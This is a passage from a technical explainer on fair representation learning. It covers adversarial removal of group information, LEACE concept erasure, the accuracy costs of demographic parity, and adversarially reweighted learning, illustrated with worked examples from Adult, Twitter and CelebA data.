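| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over chance for sentiment and race, but only about a sixth for gender.

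Leakage was worse when group and label were correlated. Elazar and Goldberg rebuilt the sentiment data so that 80% of the positive tweets came from one racial group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other. Because an attacker could then guess race fairly well from sentiment alone, they trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, where sentiment doesn't predict race. The attacker guessed race correctly 73.5% of the time when the sentiment model was trained without an adversary and 60.6% when it was trained with one.

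Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, trained about 3,000 models on Adult and on images of digits with coloured backgrounds. The methods included four versions of Madras and colleagues' LAFTR. The models became more biased as the correlation between group and label in the training data rose, and the representations of every type of bias-mitigation model still contained sensitive information. Reddy and colleagues attribute the methods' successes to loss functions that balance the subgroups. They reported each method's best test result over many settings, so their comparison overstates how well the methods perform.

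### Why the adversary falls to chance too early

The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture in Elazar and Goldberg's test, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap between 49.0% and 56.0%. A more likely cause is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains. Suppose the encoder outputs 1 for men and −1 for women, and the adversary learns to guess "man" for positive numbers. If the encoder then swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong about everyone until it learns the new rule. Over many such swaps its accuracy can average 50%, even though the representation always reveals sex perfectly. An attacker trained on the frozen encoder would learn the rule at once.

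Real training is less extreme, but the adversary's accuracy did fluctuate around 50%. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the adversary at intervals and giving it a head start on the encoder. Neither worked better than simpler changes such as enlarging the adversary, so the moving target may be only part of the explanation.

An adversary at chance can also stop giving the encoder a gradient for removing the group information that remains. If it assigns everyone a probability of 0.5 whatever the representation contains, small changes to the representation don't affect its loss, so the reversed gradient is zero.

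Most of the leakage came from the recurrent part of the encoder, which combines the words. Joining a leaky recurrent part to cleaner word vectors let an attacker reach 67.8% accuracy, against 59.3% for the reverse combination. Rare words may also have contributed, because the adversary has few chances to correct how the encoder handles them. Tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified the same way contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Overfitting was not the cause, since the encoder leaked even on its own training tweets. Attackers tested on a held-out tenth of those tweets were right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time.

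### A probe for the group also uses the task

Better training could in principle fix all of these problems. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, identified another that comes from the correlation itself. A probe is any classifier trained to predict the group from a representation, so adversaries and attackers are both probes. Removing group information with a probe works properly only if the probe relies on features that gender itself produces. Kumar and colleagues proved that it may also use features that belong to the task, even under very favourable conditions:

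- The representation is fixed, and some of its numbers depend only on gender while the others depend only on the task.
- A linear probe could identify everyone's gender correctly from the gender features alone.
- Among the people closest to that probe's decision boundary, the task features also separate men from women.
- Training maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest person.

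Their lemma is that the trained probe then gives the task features some weight, although it gains no accuracy by doing so.

Suppose the task is to predict profession, and the model has one feature for profession and one for gender. Typical men have a gender feature of 1 and a profession feature of 0.5, and typical women have −1 and −0.5. A few people break this pattern, with men at 2 and −0.5 and women at −2 and 0.5. A probe that predicts gender from the gender feature alone has a margin of 1. If the probe also uses the profession feature, with half as much weight, the margin rises to 1.12. This is because the typical people move away from the boundary, while the exceptions move closer but are still further from it than the typical people.

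The general proof tilts the clean probe in the same way. If $w_g$ is the clean probe's weight vector, $z_g$ the gender features, $z_t$ the task features and $\epsilon$ a direction of length 1 that separates the closest people, the tilted probe is

$$c_\alpha(z)=\alpha\,(w_g\cdot z_g)+\lVert w_g\rVert\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,(\epsilon\cdot z_t)$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the clean probe. At $\alpha=0.99$ the gender features lose only 1% of their weight, while the task features are multiplied by 0.14. A small enough tilt therefore always adds more margin for the people closest to the decision boundary than it takes away. The same argument applies to the main classifier, which may use gender features even when the task features would suffice.

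### Two encoders that the adversary cannot tell apart

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the consequence for adversarial training with an encoder that must combine a profession feature and a gender feature into one number. The classifier predicts profession from the number's sign. The adversary can only multiply the number by a constant and predict gender from the sign of the result. The values below fit their example, with four equally large sets of people.

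| | Profession feature | Gender feature | Encoder using profession only | Encoder using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female nurses | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Female engineers | 4 | −1 | 4 | 2.12 |
| Male nurses | −4 | 1 | −4 | −2.12 |

Each person's output has the same sign with either encoder, so in both cases the classifier is right about every profession and the adversary is right about gender exactly half the time. But the person closest to the boundary is 1 away with the first encoder and 1.41 away with the second, so training for a large margin favours the second, which uses gender. With that encoder, changing a male engineer's gender feature from 1 to −1 would move his output from 1.41 to 0, where the classifier could no longer recognise his profession.

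Kumar and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, there is always an encoder that uses gender features and has the same adversary accuracy as the correct encoder but a larger task margin. They also proved that this encoder can do better on the full adversarial objective, which rewards the encoder for the adversary's failures, if two further conditions hold. Group and label must agree for the people closest to the classifier's boundary, and the gender features must predict the task label for those people more strongly than they predict gender for the people closest to the adversary's boundary.

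### What happened as the correlation rose

To test the theory on text, Kumar and colleagues varied $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the task label and the attribute label agree. At $\kappa=0.5$ the labels are unrelated, and at $\kappa=1$ one determines the other. One dataset was Multi-NLI, where a model must judge whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first. The attribute to remove was the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody", which are more common in contradictions. They also used Elazar and Goldberg's Twitter data, with gender as the attribute for mention detection and race for sentiment. In a synthetic dataset, the task was to spot number words, and the attribute was the length of the text.

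Leakage alone doesn't show that a classifier uses the group, because it may ignore that part of the representation. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a spuriousness score, based on accuracy for the examples that break the correlation. In income prediction, where men earn more, those would be high-earning women and low-earning men. For a classifier $f$ the score is

$$\psi(f)=\left|\,1-\frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on the exceptions}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the exceptions}}\,\right|$$

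The clean classifier is trained on only one group, so group membership can't help it predict the label. If it is right on about 80% of the exceptions and $f$ on about 60%, the score is $|0.8 - 0.6| / 0.8 = 0.25$. On the synthetic data, a text's length could also be changed directly, and the resulting change in the prediction correlated with the score at 0.83 or more. The score has two weaknesses. The clean classifier may do poorly on a group it never saw in training, and because the score uses an absolute value, a classifier that outperforms the clean one also gets a positive score.

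For adversarial removal, the encoder, classifier and adversary were trained together, using the adversary weight that worked best. On Multi-NLI this lowered the spuriousness score compared with ERM at every correlation, but left it well above zero. On both Twitter tasks it did not reduce the score significantly. On the synthetic data with noisy labels, the ERM classifier scored zero but the adversarially trained one did not. When adversarial training started from a clean classifier on Multi-NLI or the synthetic data, the classifier began to use the attribute.

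On Multi-NLI, adversarial training lowered a probe's accuracy only to a level that rose with $\kappa$. A probe can reach this level on any representation that predicts the task well, because it can guess the attribute from the task label and be correct in a fraction $\kappa$ of cases. In the training records of Adult-Confounded, that fraction is 94%. A probe with 94% accuracy might therefore be using only income, the task label, or it might be using remaining information about sex that happens to give the same accuracy.

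Null-space projection removes group information without training networks against each other. It trains a linear probe to predict the group from a finished representation, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. In the earlier example with typical men at 1 and 0.5, the tilted probe's direction passes exactly through the typical men and women. A single projection therefore sets both features to zero for these men and women, destroying all information about their professions.

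Kumar and colleagues applied this method to clean classifiers, which it should have left unchanged. On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every correlation, and it fell faster at higher correlations. On Multi-NLI it fell to chance at every $\kappa$ above 0.5, and on the Twitter tasks it fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. By the time accuracy first dropped on the synthetic data at $\kappa=0.8$, changing a text's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the projections began. Retraining the classifier after each projection reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

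### How far the assumptions limit the result

The lemma depends on the few people closest to the boundary, whereas $\kappa$ describes everyone. Kumar and colleagues proved that the condition on those few people is necessary as well as sufficient when gender is a single feature. In the earlier example, adding one man with a gender feature of 1 and a profession feature of −0.5 would make the clean probe optimal again. A large dataset may well contain such a person even when the correlation is strong. The lemma also requires sex to be perfectly separable, which it rarely is in real data.

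The theorem about encoders is modest too. It shows that training can improve on the correct encoder by adding some gender information, but the proof needs only a tiny amount and doesn't show how much information training would add. The theorem also depends on the adversary being weak. In the table of engineers and nurses, the exceptions are always further from zero than the typical people, so an adversary with a hidden layer could identify everyone's gender from either encoder's output.

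The frozen encoder matters less, because removal still failed when Kumar and colleagues let the whole language model adapt in their text experiments on real data. But those experiments used about 8,000 training examples per dataset and a linear adversary that did not see the task label, so they don't show whether removal would also fail with the equalized-odds adversary of Madras and colleagues, which does see it. Part of the failure also came from training. On the synthetic data, the classifier relied less on text length when Kumar and colleagues increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

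### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier adversary weights and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8% when the main task was sentiment, and its accuracy at predicting gender from 58.5% to 54.1%. For age, the attacker's lowest accuracy was 53.2%, with five times the usual adversary weight and a loss of 3.5 points in task accuracy. The same weight reduced the sentiment classifier to chance accuracy, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task.

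With the 80% correlation, a stronger adversary often increased leakage. Larger adversaries raised the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%, and using two adversaries raised it to 70.8%. Using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%, but also reduced task accuracy from 76.8% to 71.5%. No setting was best across the tasks, and none stopped the leakage.

### Removal with a guarantee

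LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the adversary with a formula. It makes the smallest change to a representation that gives every group the same average. No linear predictor can then guess the group with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This guarantee covers linear predictors on the data used to fit the formula. For two groups, LEACE has to delete only one direction.

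He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this guarantee has a cost when group and label are correlated. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the base rates of men and women, and let $S$ be a linear score computed from the representation. If the average score depends on sex only through the label, then

$$\mathbb E[S\mid\text{man}]-\mathbb E[S\mid\text{woman}]=\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[S\mid Y=1]-\mathbb E[S\mid Y=0]\big)$$

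LEACE makes the left side zero. When $\beta$ is not zero, the score must then either have the same average across labels or differ by sex among people with the same label.

In the training records of Adult-Confounded, $\beta$ is 0.88. Suppose a score averages 0 for low-earning men and 1 for high-earning men, and the gap between low-earning and high-earning women is also 1. For the two sexes to have the same average, women must score 0.88 higher than men in the same income group, at 0.88 and 1.88. Both sexes then average 0.94, but a linear attacker given a person's income can use the score to guess their sex. The averages are also equal only under the training correlation. With the reversed base rates of the test records, the same scores would average 0.06 for men and 1.82 for women.

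Using a nonlinear method doesn't remove this conflict. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the representation and the attribute, so no attacker can learn anything about the attribute from the representation alone. He and colleagues proved that if group and label are correlated, and a perfectly erased representation still carries any information about the label, it must reveal something about the group among people with the same label.

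Even when group and label are uncorrelated, a representation can hide the group overall but reveal it within each label. On balanced data, a representation with no group information guarantees demographic parity but not equalized odds, although Elazar and Goldberg argue in their appendix that it guarantees both. For example, a bit that is 1 for high-earning women and low-earning men, and 0 for everyone else, reveals nothing about sex on balanced data. But a classifier that outputs the bit predicts high earnings for every high-earning woman and no high-earning man.

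He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces, with four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes. In one pair, the task was to detect smiling and the attribute to hide was high cheekbones. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged about 0.54 to 0.55, but neural attackers reached 0.86 to 0.90. Among photographs with the same task label, the attackers kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of the advantage over chance that they had before erasure. Much of this leakage was nonlinear and did not depend on the correlation between task and hidden attribute, but the linear part did. For one encoder, a linear attacker given the task label averaged an AUC of 0.58 over all pairs and 0.62 over the most correlated third. Information also leaked within each diagnosis in chest X-rays.

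Two later variants of LEACE try to keep more task-relevant information. One, now called SPLINCE, was introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) and also preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. On two text datasets, it tended to keep average and worst-group accuracy higher than earlier methods did when group and label were highly correlated. But He and colleagues' theorem implies that it must leave linear group information within at least one label. They also note that for a binary attribute, an unregularised linear classifier retrained after SPLINCE makes the same predictions as one retrained after LEACE, so any advantage must come from something else, such as regularisation.

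He and colleagues instead proposed removing the average differences between groups within each label, a linear counterpart of equalized odds. It deletes up to two directions and allows the representation to keep any information about the group that the label carries. On CelebA, it left slightly less leakage within labels than LEACE did, but neural attackers still succeeded. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls removal that holds against nonlinear attackers "largely an open problem".

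An auditor can certify a representation against every attacker if the representation can take only a few values, like the clusters of Zemel and colleagues. The best attacker's score, on the scale that Madras and colleagues use, is then half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of men and women at each value. The auditor can estimate those shares from a sample with a known margin of error. The certificate holds only while the base rates stay the same, because a change in one group's base rate alters that group's shares even if the encoder doesn't change.

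## The accuracy cost of hiding the group when base rates differ

If an encoder hid the group from every possible attacker, any classifier that used only its output would satisfy demographic parity. When base rates differ, such a classifier must make some mistakes. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

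### Why the errors must add up

Suppose 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, roughly as in the Adult dataset, and a classifier predicts a high income for 20% of each sex. Of every 100 men, 31 are high earners but only 20 are predicted to be, so the classifier misses at least 11. Of every 100 women, 11 are high earners but 20 are predicted to be, so at least 9 of those predictions are wrong. The error rates for men and women therefore add up to at least 20%.

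Changing the share of positive predictions doesn't help. Let $p_m$ and $p_w$ be the base rates of men and women, and $q$ the share of each sex that gets a positive prediction. Then

$$\text{Err}_m+\text{Err}_w\ \ge\ |p_m-q|+|q-p_w|\ \ge\ |p_m-p_w|$$

The first inequality comes from the counting argument. The second holds because going from $p_m$ to $p_w$ through $q$ can't be shorter than going directly. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the difference between $p_m$ and $p_w$.

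Since the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, it covers every method that achieves demographic parity. The bound also doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so a small minority can suffer nearly all the errors with little effect on overall accuracy. In general the bound can't be improved. If every man and no woman had the positive label, predicting "yes" for everyone would be wrong about all the women and none of the men, and the error rates would add up to exactly 1, which is the bound in this case.

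Real encoders hide the group only partly, which weakens the bound. If the best possible adversary scores $s$ on the scale of Madras and colleagues, where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is perfect, the two groups' rates of positive predictions can differ by up to $s$, and

$$\text{Err}_m+\text{Err}_w\ \ge\ |p_m-p_w|-s$$

The same inequality holds with the classifier's own gap in positive predictions in place of $s$. An auditor can also use the inequality to detect leakage. If the base rates differ by 0.88 and a classifier built on the representation has error rates that add up to 0.30, some adversary must be able to score at least 0.58, even if the one used in training performed at chance.

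### What parity cost on Adult

Zhao and Gordon tested the theory on the Adult dataset, where they reported a base-rate difference of 0.196. They trained a network with three hidden layers, first without an adversary and then with one that predicted sex from the last hidden layer. The final column below gives the bound, computed from each model's gap in positive predictions.

| Adversary weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in positive predictions | Lower bound on the sum |
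|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.164 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.168 |

With a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the gap in positive predictions while lowering overall accuracy by less than one point. This is consistent with the theorem because the ordinary network's error rates already summed to 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.196 that exact parity requires. The network made those errors because the features don't fully determine income, and the adversary mostly changed which people it misclassified.

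Raising the weight from 5 to 50 shrank the gap by only another 0.4 points, while the overall error rose by 3.5 points. All the results are consistent with the theory, as Zhao and Gordon say, but the bound rose by only 0.004 between those two rows. Most of this last increase in error must have another cause, such as an adversary weighted so heavily that it disrupted training.

The bound is therefore a poor estimate of the accuracy actually lost when labels are noisy. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) derived the exact minimum error under demographic parity for noisy data with any number of groups and classes, assuming the classifier can use group membership and randomise its predictions. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) addresses the related problem of minimising error when a limited disparity is allowed.

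### The bound on Adult-Confounded

In the training records of Adult-Confounded, 94% of men and 6% of women are high earners, so under demographic parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.88. Zhao and Gordon didn't study this dataset, but the bound follows from their proof. The table assumes an ideal classifier, which is given everyone's income and makes only the errors needed to satisfy parity. About 67% of the records are of men.

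| Share of each sex predicted to be high earners | Error rate, men | Error rate, women | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0% | 88% | 71% |
| 50% | 44% | 44% | 56% |
| 6% | 88% | 0% | 41% |

Exact parity therefore caps training accuracy at about 71%, only six points better than predicting a high income for everyone. To reach the cap, the classifier must be right about every man and wrong about 88% of women. Training that minimises average loss favours this solution because women are the smaller group. Max-min fairness, measured by accuracy, would favour the middle row, where accuracy is barely above 50% for each sex. On the original Adult data, the same calculation gives a cap of about 94%, well above the accuracy of any real classifier.

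Some loss of training accuracy is desirable here, because using sex helps the classifier fit the training labels. But parity does more than remove this shortcut, because at the cap the classifier has to treat low-earning men and low-earning women in opposite ways to make the totals match.

Zhao and Gordon also proved the more encouraging result that hiding the group can bring the groups' error rates closer together. This requires fairly clean labels and nearly the same best prediction for men and women with the same features. Even on Adult, the difference in error rates barely moved, from 11.5 points without an adversary to between 10.6 and 11.6 with one. Confounding violates the second condition. The resampling by Creager and colleagues multiplies the odds of a high income by about 35 for non-Black men and halves them for non-Black women. A non-Black man whose other features gave him a 10%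 chance of a high income in the original table has about an 80% chance in the altered one, while a non-Black woman's chance falls from 60% to about 44%. The best prediction therefore changes from low to high income for him and from high to low for her.

### Parity in training can disappear after a reversal

The theorem limits accuracy only on data where parity holds, and a change in base rates can break parity. The ideal classifier that reaches the 71% cap predicts a high income for every high earner, about 94% of low-earning women and no low-earning men. If those rates stay the same when the base rates reverse, the classifier predicts a high income for 6% of men and nearly 100% of women, a gap of 94 points. Its accuracy rises to 98% because few women in the test records are low earners.

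No useful classifier could keep parity through this reversal. When a group's base rate changes, its share of positive predictions changes by that amount multiplied by the difference TPR − FPR, where TPR is the group's true positive rate and FPR is its false positive rate. The men's base rate falls by 0.88 and the women's rises by 0.88. To keep the shares equal before and after, TPR − FPR for men must be the negative of TPR − FPR for women. The classifier would then be worse than chance for one sex, or no better than chance for both.

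### Equalized odds permits a perfect classifier

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are, and Zhao and Gordon's bound doesn't stand in its way. If both groups have true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$, their shares of positive predictions differ by

$$|T-F|\cdot|p_m-p_w|$$

For a perfect classifier this equals the full difference in base rates, and the lower bound on the errors falls to zero.

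The advantage doesn't require a perfect classifier. A classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both sexes is 80% accurate on Adult-Confounded, which is above the cap for parity. If those rates stay the same, it is also 80% accurate after the reversal. The gap in positive prediction rates between the sexes is 53 percentage points in both datasets, favouring men before the reversal and women after it. The census features may not be informative enough to achieve these rates without using sex.

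Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) used this to design CFAIR in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. Like the equalized-odds version of LAFTR, CFAIR hides the group among people with the same label, but it uses one adversary for high earners and another for everyone else. They proved that if the hiding is perfect, no classifier built on the representation has a larger gap in positive predictions than one that predicts every label correctly.

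CFAIR also changes the label loss, giving the false positive and false negative rates equal weight however common each label is. The purpose is to equalise the two groups' overall error rates as well. Under equalized odds, those error rates differ by

$$|p_m-p_w|\cdot|\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}|$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The difference disappears when the two rates are equal, even if both are high.

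Zhao and colleagues compared CFAIR with an ordinary network, LAFTR, Edwards and Storkey's method for demographic parity, and a version of CFAIR that kept the ordinary label loss. On Adult, CFAIR brought the difference in error rates between men and women almost to zero at the highest adversary weight, while every other method left it at around 12 points. LAFTR and both versions of CFAIR had small equalized-odds gaps. Edwards and Storkey's method, which was designed to reduce the gap in positive predictions, reduced that gap the most.

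CFAIR achieved this with a much higher sum of error rates on Adult. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, so training with a loss that weights the false positive and false negative rates equally produces many false positives in order to find a few more high earners. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds with a false negative rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 7%. It misclassifies about 19% of men and 11% of women. If training moves both rates to 18%, it misclassifies about 18% of each sex, which is one point lower for men and seven points higher for women.

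The results were better on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants labeled by whether they reoffended within two years. The sensitive attribute was race, and the base rates were 40% for white defendants and 53% for Black defendants. All the fair methods lost accuracy as the adversary's weight rose, but CFAIR lost the least. The two labels are almost equally common in COMPAS, so balancing the error rates reduced accuracy only slightly. Equalized odds removes the minimum error that demographic parity imposes, but training may still not find an accurate classifier.

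### No representation is fair for every population

Zemel and colleagues had hoped that a data owner could clean a dataset once and then let others train any classifier on it. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, showed that no useful representation makes this possible without limits on where people apply it. Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, give a short proof. If a representation takes at least two values, some classifier built on it gives positive predictions for some people and negative predictions for others. There must then be people in one group who get one prediction and people in the other group who get the opposite. In a population made up only of those people, the two groups' rates of positive predictions differ by 100 percentage points.

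Suppose a representation records only whether a person has a degree. If equal shares of men and women in a town have degrees, every classifier that uses only this representation satisfies demographic parity across the town. But if all the men who apply for a certain job have degrees and none of the women do, an employer who accepts everyone with a degree accepts only men.

Lechner and Ben-David acknowledge that such an extreme set of applicants is unlikely, but argue that ordinary differences between applicant pools will also affect fairness. But one of their illustrations is misleading. It contrasts a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. Changing the groups' sizes can't break demographic parity by itself, because the criterion compares rates within groups. The makeup of at least one group must change too.

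The proof also allows for a user who wants to discriminate and picks the least fair classifier available. A user who wanted only accuracy might choose a fairer one, but a data owner who promises that every classifier will be fair is promising protection even against users who want to discriminate.

Equalized odds can't be guaranteed across tasks either, even in a fixed population. Lechner and Ben-David considered two tasks whose labels are neither identical nor exact opposites, and whose base rates differ between groups in at least one task. They proved that no representation can both allow a perfect classifier for each task and ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds on both. If one could, the perfect classifier for the first task would have to satisfy equalized odds when judged by the second task's labels, and the reverse. Together, these conditions require a single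 classifier to satisfy both equalized odds and sufficiency, which is impossible here because the base rates differ. This result is compatible with the medical experiment of Madras and colleagues, whose representation reduced unfairness on ten new tasks but didn't eliminate it or allow perfect predictions.

### What remains possible for a known task and a limited shift

Lechner and Ben-David accept that demographic parity is achievable when the designer knows the population and it stays fixed. They ask designers to state the range of tasks and populations that a guarantee covers. A guarantee also applies only to a representation used alone. In one of their examples, two features each satisfy equalized odds, but they agree for everyone in one group and disagree for everyone in the other, so a user who has both can identify each person's group perfectly.

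A guarantee can also survive a small change in the population. Let $\varepsilon_m$ be the largest amount by which the share of men with any given set of characteristics can change, and $\varepsilon_w$ the same for women. If the best adversary scores $s$ before the change, its score afterwards is at most

$$s+\varepsilon_m+\varepsilon_w$$

Like the bound on errors, this follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the best adversary scores 0.05 and each group's base rate then moves by at most two points, while high earners and low earners of each sex look the same as before. The score can't exceed 0.09, so no classifier built on the representation can have a gap above nine points. In Lechner and Ben-David's proof, the population may change almost completely, so the formula allows any gap. The formula is equally uninformative about the reversal in Adult-Confounded.

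A known classifier allows a tighter limit than a representation that anyone may use. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, proved that if only the base rates change, the gap between two groups grows by at most

$$B_m\,|T_m-F_m|+B_w\,|T_w-F_w|$$

where $B_m$ and $B_w$ limit the changes in base rate. The logistic regression that Zhang and colleagues trained for equalized odds on Adult has a difference of about 0.49 between its true and false positive rates for each sex. A two-point change in each base rate could therefore widen its gap by no more than about two points. For the ideal classifier at the 71% cap, the formula gives exactly the 94-point gap that appears after the reversal. The formula also shows that an accurate classifier is more exposed to changes in base rates than one that guesses.

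Chen and colleagues compared their limits with about 1.6 million American census records from 2014 to 2018, using sex as the group and an income above $50,000 as the label. For classifiers trained on a state's 2014 data and tested on the same state in 2018, the limit was higher than the actual change in the gap but of the same order of magnitude. When a classifier was moved from one state to another, people's features differed more than their labels. A second limit, designed for changes in features, was useful only for some decision thresholds. When features and base rates both shift, the sum of the two limits isn't a valid limit.

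## Adversarially reweighted learning, in which an adversary weights the examples

ARL pursues max-min fairness without knowing anyone's sensitive attribute.

If the groups were known, training for that goal would be straightforward. Let $L_s(\theta)$ be the average loss in group $s$ for a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and let the weights $\lambda_s$ be non-negative and add up to 1. The objective is

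$$\min_\theta\ \max_\lambda\ \sum_{s}\lambda_s L_s(\theta)$$

The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so the classifier that minimises this maximum makes the worst group's loss as low as possible. A program can alternate between moving weight towards the worst group and retraining the classifier. Lahoti and colleagues start from this game and then remove the group labels, which makes $L_s$ impossible to compute.

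### Robust optimisation over every large group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues proposed an answer in 2018, based on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case over many possible populations. The user chooses a share $\alpha$ of the data as the smallest group size that matters. The method then tries to improve performance on the worst-served set of people of at least that size. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

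$$\max_{|Q|\ \ge\ \alpha n}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is person $i$'s loss and $Q$ is any set of people in the training data. No search is needed to find the worst set, because it consists of the people with the largest losses. Any real group of at least that size has an average loss no higher than this maximum, so the method protects every such group in the training data at once, including groups that nobody thought to check.

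But the worst-served set may not resemble any real group. Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, the classifier is otherwise nearly always right, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Then about half of the worst-served fifth are people with wrong labels, and training pushes the classifier to reproduce those mistakes. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Hashimoto and colleagues pointed out this risk themselves.

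### Errors that a simple rule can find

ARL narrows the search to errors that a simple rule can locate. Take a family $\mathcal F$ of rules that answer yes or no for any combination of features $x$ and label $y$. A subgroup $S$ is computationally identifiable if some rule $f$ in the family satisfies

$$f(x,y)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad (x,y)\in S$$

In the Adult dataset, part-time workers with high incomes are identifiable in this sense because a rule can pick them out using only working hours and the income label. Records with random labelling errors are identifiable only if the family contains rules complicated enough to memorise individual records.

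With the sex column deleted from the Adult dataset, no simple rule picks out all the women and nobody else, so the definition describes an ideal. In practice, ARL only needs a region where errors are common and the badly served group is over-represented.

### How an adversary's output becomes a weight

Training alternates between the classifier and the adversary. The classifier computes a score from each person's features, and the program computes the loss. The adversary receives the same features and the true label, and outputs a number $f_i$ between 0 and 1. The program converts these numbers into weights, then updates the classifier to lower the weighted loss and the adversary to raise it. Only the adversary needs the true label as an input, and it isn't used after training.

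The weights need limits. An adversary that could choose any weights would raise all of them forever, a negative weight would reward the classifier for a mistake, and a weight of zero would remove a person from training. Lahoti and colleagues therefore calculate the weight of person $i$, among $n$ people, as

$$\lambda_i = 1+n\cdot\frac{f_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j}$$

Suppose the adversary receives only working hours and recorded income, and in earlier batches the classifier often misclassified part-time workers with high incomes. The next batch contains five people. Person B has a high income that is wrongly recorded as low.

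| Person | Hours | Recorded income | Classifier's score | Loss | Adversary's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full-time | High | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| B | Full-time | Low (an error) | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| C | Part-time | Low | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| D | Part-time | High | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| E | Part-time | High | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The adversary's outputs add up to 2.5, so each weight is $1+2f_i$. D and E make up 40% of the batch and get 52% of the weight. B has by far the largest loss but the smallest weight. This is because the adversary must give the same output to everyone with the same hours and recorded income, and the classifier is usually right about full-time workers with low incomes. Robust optimisation with $\alpha=0.2$ would put all the weight on B.

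The weights always average 2, which makes it possible to split the objective into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i\ell_i=\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\frac{\sum_i f_i\ell_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The first part is the ordinary ERM loss, and the second is an average that the adversary controls. ARL therefore trades off average against worst-case performance. If the adversary concentrated entirely on a group with 5% of the records, that group would have 52.5% of the total weight, compared with 100% in the game with known groups.

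The same expression shows how the adversary learns. Call its weighted average $A$. Raising $f_i$ slightly changes $A$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial f_i}=\frac{\ell_i-A}{\sum_j f_j}$$

so the adversary's update pushes up the outputs for people whose loss is above $A$ and pushes down the rest. In the example $A$ is 1.05, and the update favours higher outputs for B, D and E. The pull from B's wrong label is weak in the long run, because other batches contain many full-time workers with low incomes whom the classifier gets right.

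A more flexible adversary could use B's other features to single out that one record. Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more flexible adversary can overfit to outliers, and they found that a linear one worked best on their small datasets. The linear adversary adds up a contribution from each feature and from the label, then converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. A conference reviewer of their paper asked whether more complex adversaries did worse because they were just finding outliers, and suggested plotting the regions that adversaries of different sizes picked out. The published paper contains no such plot, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

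A linear adversary also misses some real patterns. If being part-time raises its output for high earners, it must do the same for low earners. The adversary therefore can't give high outputs to part-time high earners and full-time low earners while giving low outputs to the other two combinations. The exceptions to a confounded correlation, such as high-earning women and low-earning men, follow this pattern.

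### Results on three datasets

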